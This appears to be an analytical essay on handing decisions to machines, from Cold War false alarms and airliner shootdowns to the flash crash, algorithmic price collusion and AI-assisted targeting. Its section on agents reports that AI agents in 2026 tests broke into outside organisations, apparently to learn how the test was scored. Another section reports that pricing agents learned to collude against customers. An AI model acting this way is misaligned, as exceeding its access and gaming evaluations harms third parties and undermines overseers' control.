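Schwartz and Horowitz write that Petrov decided not to report the warning and that reporting it could have led Soviet leaders to retaliate immediately. This account probably overstates his role. The computers may have alerted the General Staff automatically, and several higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm. Soviet forces also seem to have planned to launch only once an attack was under way, so leaders would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Before that, they would probably have done no more than issue a preliminary command to ready their forces.

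Three and a half weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet air defences mistook a Korean airliner for an American reconnaissance plane. A fighter pilot reported its flashing lights, but his controllers did not infer that it might be a civilian plane. They ordered him to fire, and all 269 people on board died.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the plane climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian identification code. But the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them and shot it down, killing 290 people.

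The US Navy's investigation found that one operator had reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground. Others then reported that the plane was descending. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the USS Stark, so he had a strong reason to fear waiting too long.

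The design of the displays did not help. Altitude appeared as a number on a small screen, and an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether a plane was climbing. But the correct information was available, and the captain of a frigate nearby had judged the aircraft harmless. An automatic rule that refused to fire on a climbing aircraft with a civilian code would probably have saved the passengers. (An enemy who knew the rule could have exploited it.)

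### The Patriot shootings

The American Patriot system can identify incoming missiles and fire at them with very little human help. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and lacked the communications to see the wider air traffic. They fired and killed both airmen. Ten days later, another false classification led a Patriot unit to shoot down an American F/A-18 and kill its pilot.

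The British inquiry found that the criteria for classifying a missile were too broad. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, a misclassification was likely even if the chance on each flight was very small.

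Automation bias cannot fully explain the loss of the Tornado, because the soldiers who fired had hardly any contrary evidence to ignore, and telling them to think harder would not have given them more.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union designed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, in case an American attack killed its leaders before they could order retaliation. The system worked roughly as follows:

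1. Soviet authorities activated it, presumably in a crisis.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker.
5. The officers could launch rockets that would transmit orders to fire to missiles in their silos.

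Perimeter kept a human step, but the officers would have struggled to check the machine because they would have been cut off from their superiors and might have had little evidence beyond the system's own sensors. Nobody outside the Russian military can say how free they were to refuse. According to the National Security Archive, the American nuclear expert Bruce Blair was uneasy that the system relied so heavily on automation and on so few people.

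Its present state is also uncertain. Schwartz and Horowitz say it may still be active in some form. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that it existed and was on duty. His statement is weak evidence about how the system works now, and Russia benefits if rivals believe him.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which removed most of its value as a deterrent. In the earlier example of a doomsday machine, a rival held back if it thought retaliation was more than 20% likely. Suppose the rival thinks killing the leaders would reduce the chance of retaliation to 10%. If a secret machine raises the true chance to 95%, the rival still believes it is 10% and attacks.

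Even a secret system can make a country's leaders confident that retaliation will follow their deaths, which gives them less reason to launch at the first warning. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, later described this as one of Perimeter's purposes.

### Whether a human in the loop saves the day

The incidents with warning systems and weapons differ in what the machine got wrong, what people did about it, and what they could check.

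| Case | Machine's output | Human response | Time | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | False alarm | Rejected it | Under 6 minutes to reject | Satellites and radars |
| June 1980 | False alarm | Rejected it | Minutes to reject | Direct data from sensors |
| September 1983 | False alarm | Rejected it | Perhaps 8–15 minutes available | Very little at first |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Correct data | Misread and overrode it | Under 4 minutes to decide | Available but not used |
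| Tornado, 2003 | Aircraft classified as a missile | Accepted it | About 1 minute to decide | Almost none |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Aircraft classified as a missile | Accepted it | Very little | Little |

In his memo, Brown credited the outcome in 1979 to the good judgement of the people involved and to the system's separate paths for warning data. The separate paths deserve at least as much credit, because officers in the American alarms could see that the processed picture did not match the sensor data. Petrov rejected his alarm without such a clear contradiction. His case is therefore the best evidence for human judgement, but also the most worrying, since another officer might have guessed differently.

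More time helps only if people can use it to find out whether a warning is real, and it can run out before they do. A month before the major alarm of November 1979, a false report of a missile off the coast of Oregon woke Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Officers took longer than that to establish conclusively that the November alarm was false.

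Another difference is that SAC could take a useful precaution without killing anyone. Its crews could start their engines and later turn them off, but the crew of the Vincennes could not undo the missile strike on the airliner. Such precautions still carry some risk, because a rival may detect them and respond. In 1980 journalists asked an American defence official whether this could start a chain reaction, and the official could not promise that it wouldn't.

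Counting the successes and failures in the table would not show how reliable people are, because a case's outcome affects whether it becomes known. Nuclear false alarms became known because somebody rejected them, and one that started a war is unlikely to have left the same kind of record. For conventional weapons, the bias is towards failures, because shooting down an airliner makes headlines and correctly sparing one usually does not. This may partly explain why nuclear officers appear careful and missile crews careless.

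Hart and Goldwater report that from January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four warnings led to a higher-level conference, and none to the final stage, which would have included the president. If the 147 cases were independent and equally difficult, we could be 95% confident that officers mistook a harmless event for an attack less than about 2% of the time. But with that many conferences, a 2% error rate would still mean about two such mistakes a year. Most of the cases were probably easy, so the record is even weaker evidence about how officers handle hard ones.

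Participants also supplied much of the evidence. Brown was defending a system he was responsible for, and Petrov described his reasoning years later. Even the best-known American anecdote is hard to date. In his memoirs, the former CIA director Robert Gates describes a 3 a.m. call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, who was told that 2,200 missiles were coming and was a minute away from telephoning the president. The National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979. But a Pentagon statement quoted in a British government note, held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, says that the alarm that day began at 10:50 a.m. The alarm of June 1980 fits the hour better, and a chip turning zeros into twos could have produced the number 2,200, but dating the call to June 1980 is only a guess.

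None of these machines learned from data, so the cases cannot show how often a learning system would fail or what its mistakes would look like. They do suggest that officers should keep the ability to check warnings against separate sensor data. After the two alarms of June 1980, SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data under most conditions before alerting the bombers. Officers could not make that comparison if a new system combined every sensor into one assessment and removed the separate displays.

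## Markets and armed forces that already delegate decisions

The Cold War warning systems followed fixed rules, and only a few of their serious alarms are public. Financial markets provide a much fuller record of rivals who delegate their strategy to machines. Trading programs interact millions of times a day and exchanges record every trade, so investigators can reconstruct a failure second by second.

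### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The trouble began with the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the report of the two federal market regulators, events unfolded as follows:

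1. At 2:32 p.m., with prices already volatile, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts. Other traders bought E-minis and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
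3. By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and orders to buy had fallen below 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to rise.
4. Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

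The fund could have sold the contracts in a single block or had a person manage the sale, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out. Its program treated heavy trading as a sign that buyers were plentiful, but high-frequency traders were largely passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before, according to the regulators' report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

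A simple model shows how this could speed up the sale. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads others to trade *k* more, on top of an ordinary volume *V*. The program's sales then settle at

0.09*V* / (1 − 0.09(1 + *k*)).

If *k* is 5, the program sells twice as fast as it would if *k* were zero. If *k* is 10, it sells about 90 times as fast, and if *k* is slightly above 10, the selling grows without limit. These values of *k* are invented, but the feedback is like that between Schelling's two warning systems.

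The high-frequency traders' programs did not need to malfunction for this to happen. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found no significant change in how those traders' holdings moved with prices as the market fell. The high-frequency traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. A regulator who tested each program alone might have approved them all.

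The order's exact role is still disputed. Half of its contracts sold after 2:45, when the E-mini was already recovering. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an SEC official, argues that the order did its damage by changing how other traders behaved. Berman rejects both the claim that high-frequency traders directly caused the crash and the claim that they stabilised prices.

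Human caution made the second half of the crash worse. Trading firms told the SEC that they cut back or stopped trading because prices were moving so fast that they suspected faulty data. Waiting is usually the right response to a doubtful missile alarm, but traders who wait also stop buying, and the price falls further. Procter & Gamble shares went from a 23% loss to a 36% loss in one minute, and too few traders trusted what they saw enough to buy. Many firms also had their own automatic pauses, which took effect at different times. Berman compares the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so nobody sees properly.

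### Programs that learned to keep prices high

The fund's selling program followed a fixed rule, but newer programs can learn from experience. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two such programs compete on price in a simulated market. They tested whether the programs would learn to collude, that is, to keep prices high by punishing any rival that cuts its price.

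The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each keeps a table of estimates, called *Q*, of the long-run profit from charging each price in each situation. After every round it corrects one entry:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best *Q* in the next situation).

Here *α* sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and *δ* sets how much future profit counts. The programs had 15 prices to choose from and stored only the last pair of prices, so each table had 3,375 entries. They first chose prices at random, then gradually stopped experimenting. They had no way to communicate, no prior information about the market and no instruction to collude.

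The pricing programs' profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

Calvano and colleagues also give good reasons to think that the high prices were not simply a failure to learn. In about half the sessions of their main example, neither program could have gained by changing its own strategy. In the rest, the possible gain was usually very small. The extra profit also shrank to 16% when *δ* was 0.35, which makes future punishment matter much less, and up to about 12% could have come from the coarse list of prices. The folk theorem allows a great many equilibria in repeated games, and these learners consistently found profitable ones without communicating.

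But with typical settings, the pricing algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to settle on a strategy. That is around 19 months at one price a minute, or over 2,300 years at one a day. Two states cannot learn to manage a nuclear crisis by trial and error.

Prices can also rise without any threat of punishment. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies pricing programs that rely on a wrong model of demand. Two rivals that seem to be cooperating may therefore just be making compatible mistakes, and their restraint could end as soon as one corrected its model.

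### Petrol stations that followed each other down

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in real prices. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The researchers had detailed price records for every station from 2016 to 2018, but did not know which ones used the software. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three things changed abruptly within four weeks: how often it changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. About 30% of stations met this test.

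Stations with no competitor in their postcode gained nothing significant from adopting. In areas with two stations, the results depended on how many adopted:

| Stations using the software | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| Neither | Baseline |
| One | None |
| Both | About 38% higher |

Managers who adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, so the researchers used adoption across a station's whole brand to help isolate the software's effect. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted it. By then, a station was more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price, so undercutting brought little benefit.

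This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but weaker evidence that the programs had learned to collude. The researchers inferred adoption from behaviour and could not see how the software worked. In a theoretical model by Brown and MacKay, competing algorithms can raise prices without any collusion. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the estimate was 28% in an earlier draft by Assad and colleagues. The published version (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) keeps the main pattern and extends it to areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted the software.

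Speed helped these rivals cooperate, whereas in a surprise attack it does the opposite. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the trigger strategy sustained cooperation if the next round counted for at least half as much as the present one. Suppose a firm values profits a year from now at 40% of today's. Cutting its price pays if its rival takes a year to respond, but not if the rival takes a month, because the next round then counts for about 93% as much as the present one. Machines that quickly detected small breaches of an arms agreement might support it in the same way, as long as a breach didn't destroy the other side's ability to respond.

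### Language models that set prices

Language models may not need long training to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a test by Fish and colleagues in which models without such training reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had instructed them to. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports an earlier simulation in which firms run by language models divided several markets among themselves without communicating. It also cites work in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of language models that shop for customers. Rivals' machines can thus reach an arrangement that harms outsiders, and in the shopping example the customers harmed had also delegated their decisions.

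These are simulations, and most real markets contain different systems. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets in which the language models differ, which is closer to the situation of states whose systems come from different suppliers.

### Where the comparison with war fails

An exchange has authority over everyone who trades on it, but nobody can suspend a war between two nuclear powers while their computers restart. The exchange could stop trading in the E-mini for five seconds without asking the fund or its rivals, and exchanges later cancelled some of the worst trades. Regulators then introduced a trading pause for any large company's shares that moved 10% or more within five minutes. According to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, by the securities industry trade association SIFMA, they also banned the placeholder quotes, some as low as a penny, that had produced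 absurd prices.

The losses were also mostly reversible, and survivors could learn from them. A sudden disruption in the market for US government bonds in October 2014 showed that the problem remained, but it gave regulators another case to study. Wars between major powers are too rare and too destructive to allow this kind of learning.

Pricing programs can also see what their rivals do. German law requires petrol stations to report price changes in real time, whereas armies hide their movements. Markets give strong evidence that programs that work well on their own can produce bad results together, and that learning programs can learn to cooperate when moves are visible and frequent. They give much less reason to expect cooperation in a crisis, where moves are neither visible nor frequent.

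### The Maven system and the war against Iran

The best-documented military system is Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a map-based program that drew on 179 sources of data in one command in 2024. Its work divides roughly like this:

| Stage | Maven | People |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Marks possible targets in images and video | Check the labels and select a target |
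| Planning a strike | Proposes and ranks aircraft or weapons | Compare the options and choose |
| Striking | Transmits the order and displays the result | Give the order |

In principle, Maven recommends and people decide. It also lets users switch between different kinds of sensor, which could help them check one against another. In exercises, a team of about 20 using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000 staff. This saves a lot of staff but leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

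The United States used Maven in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that the system helped American forces strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Most of the claims about Maven's contribution come from people with a stake in it. Palantir's technology chief said in an interview, reported in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), that people would remember the campaign as the first large one driven by AI. But Palantir and the Pentagon declined to comment on how Maven performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear exactly how American forces were using Maven.

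Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, RTÉ reported. Nobody has published how long those decisions took. One team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each, and ten teams sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes. These figures may be misleading, because planners had presumably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war. Even if Cooper's statement is true, it doesn't show whether the reviewers added anything to the machine's judgement.

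On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had changed. Klare describes a preliminary military assessment that the site entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, so the role of AI remains unclear. If the outdated maps caused the error, an officer who checked a machine-generated target against them would have confirmed the target.

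Claude, Anthropic's language model, was one part of Maven, according to Defense One (2026), although some reports gave the impression that it was running the targeting. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, has said language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, which goes well beyond labelling vehicles.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing before the war about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon told its contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the department. A senior Pentagon official then admitted that the department had depended on a single AI supplier and promised it would not do so again. Using several suppliers would make the department less dependent on one company,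 but their models might still make errors in the same cases.

Maven is also spreading. NATO acquired a version in 2025, and in March 2026 the Pentagon decided to give it a permanent place in its budget. In the delegation game, governments would do this if they believed that faster decisions brought a large advantage. We can't learn from the war against Iran what happens when two equally matched rivals both use such systems, and the flash crash suggests that testing one side's system alone may not reveal it either.

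### Gaza and Ukraine

Kahn and colleagues report that Israel has used the Gospel and Lavender systems to recommend targets in Gaza and to search large databases of suspected fighters. Early press reports claimed that operators had only seconds to approve a target suggested by Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. The Israeli military told the Guardian in 2024 that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people it could attack.

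If Kahn and colleagues are right, people made the decisive choice when they set the rule for accepting identifications, before any particular name appeared. Suppose commanders accept every identification that is at least 90% likely to be correct, and the accepted ones are 95% likely on average. Of 1,000 people identified, about 50 will be the wrong person, even if the machine's estimates are perfect and no operator suffers from automation bias. Such a rule settles many cases in advance, so asking whether a human approved each strike misses much of what commanders have delegated.

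Ukraine uses systems called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine data from battlefield sensors and make recommendations. Kahn and colleagues' account relies partly on Ukraine's own defence ministry and does not show how often soldiers reject the advice.

Everyday office software may matter too. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as AI tools become routine across defence organisations, people may give up careful thought for speed. An officer who has relied on AI summaries of reports all year may not read the originals in a crisis.

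### Agents that acted against outsiders

Military targeting systems are aimed at an enemy, but in 2026 AI agents, which are programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with their task. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

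Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. AI agents reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authority. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI agents had probed American government websites. A delegate can therefore act against a third party, even a government, when its principal did not intend it to.

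The companies were testing these agents, and no armed force had deployed them, so the cases do not show how often a military system would do the same. But they do point to an outcome missing from the models of delegation described earlier, in which a machine either follows its instructions or starts an accidental war with the rival. A state's agent could instead damage a neutral country or an ally, bringing in a player that neither side had considered.

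The victim would also have to guess whether the attack was deliberate. Suppose a rival launches one deliberate intrusion a year and its agents cause one by mistake. Without other evidence, an intrusion is 50% likely to be deliberate. If the agents cause nine by mistake, the figure falls to 10%. The victim then has less reason to retaliate, but the rival has a better excuse for a deliberate attack.

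The principal may also not know whether its own agents carried out an attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a foreign government, the US government could have sincerely denied American involvement for days and been wrong.

### Pledges to keep people in control of nuclear weapons

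Several governments have promised not to hand nuclear decisions to machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired American general Shanahan shows that these promises differ in what they cover.

| Statement | Who made it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UN working paper, 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | Human control over actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions; AI not mentioned |
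| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Nearly 60 countries by October 2024 | Military AI in general; a nuclear clause in the draft disappeared from the final text |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | Human judgement in authorising and carrying out a launch; not binding |

Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither of the two nuclear statements. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised human control in some form, so three of these five must have done so separately, and the other two have not.

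The word "informing" in the 2022 paper matters because a pledge that covers only the launch leaves governments free to let machines shape everything a leader knows beforehand. The Soviet Perimeter system would have satisfied a launch-only pledge, because officers took the last step. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considered its use in neighbouring systems almost certain. A conventional intelligence program might misidentify a convoy, and the error could reach a president in a summary that didn't mention AI. He therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

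Rivals would struggle to verify any of these pledges. An inspector could confirm that an officer has to turn a key, but not that the officer has independent evidence or enough time to use it. The owner of the software can also change it after the inspection, a problem that also arises with programs that read each other's code. Governments give up almost nothing by making such promises, so rivals learn little from them. Leaders' reluctance to give up control is probably better protection than the pledges, though it doesn't stop AI from influencing what leaders believe.

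### A channel for AI incidents

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks. According to Axios, Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange is due by November, so there is no record yet of how either government would use the channel.

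A message to the rival could help most when an agent has done something that its government did not intend. Without one, the rival would see only an attack, as the language models in Payne's crisis games did when none of them disclosed an accident. A deliberate attacker could also claim an accident, so the message needs evidence that is hard to fake, such as activity records that outsiders can check, or an action that an attacker would not want to take, such as shutting down the agents involved.

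Governments could also share some information before anything goes wrong. The United States and Russia have long notified each other of certain missile launches so that a test does not look like an attack. The United States and China could do the same for large tests of agents that might reach outside networks. Such a warning would reveal much less than a program's code, but it would not cover tests that a company believed it had safely contained, as OpenAI did in July.

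Good records may matter as much as the channel. The SEC needed three months to collect and match the share-trading data from the flash crash, and Berman called for a single audit trail covering every order. OpenAI needed about a week to identify its own agents, even though it ran the test. A government that receives an urgent question through the new channel may have to reply that it does not know yet, and the other side would then have to decide how long to wait.
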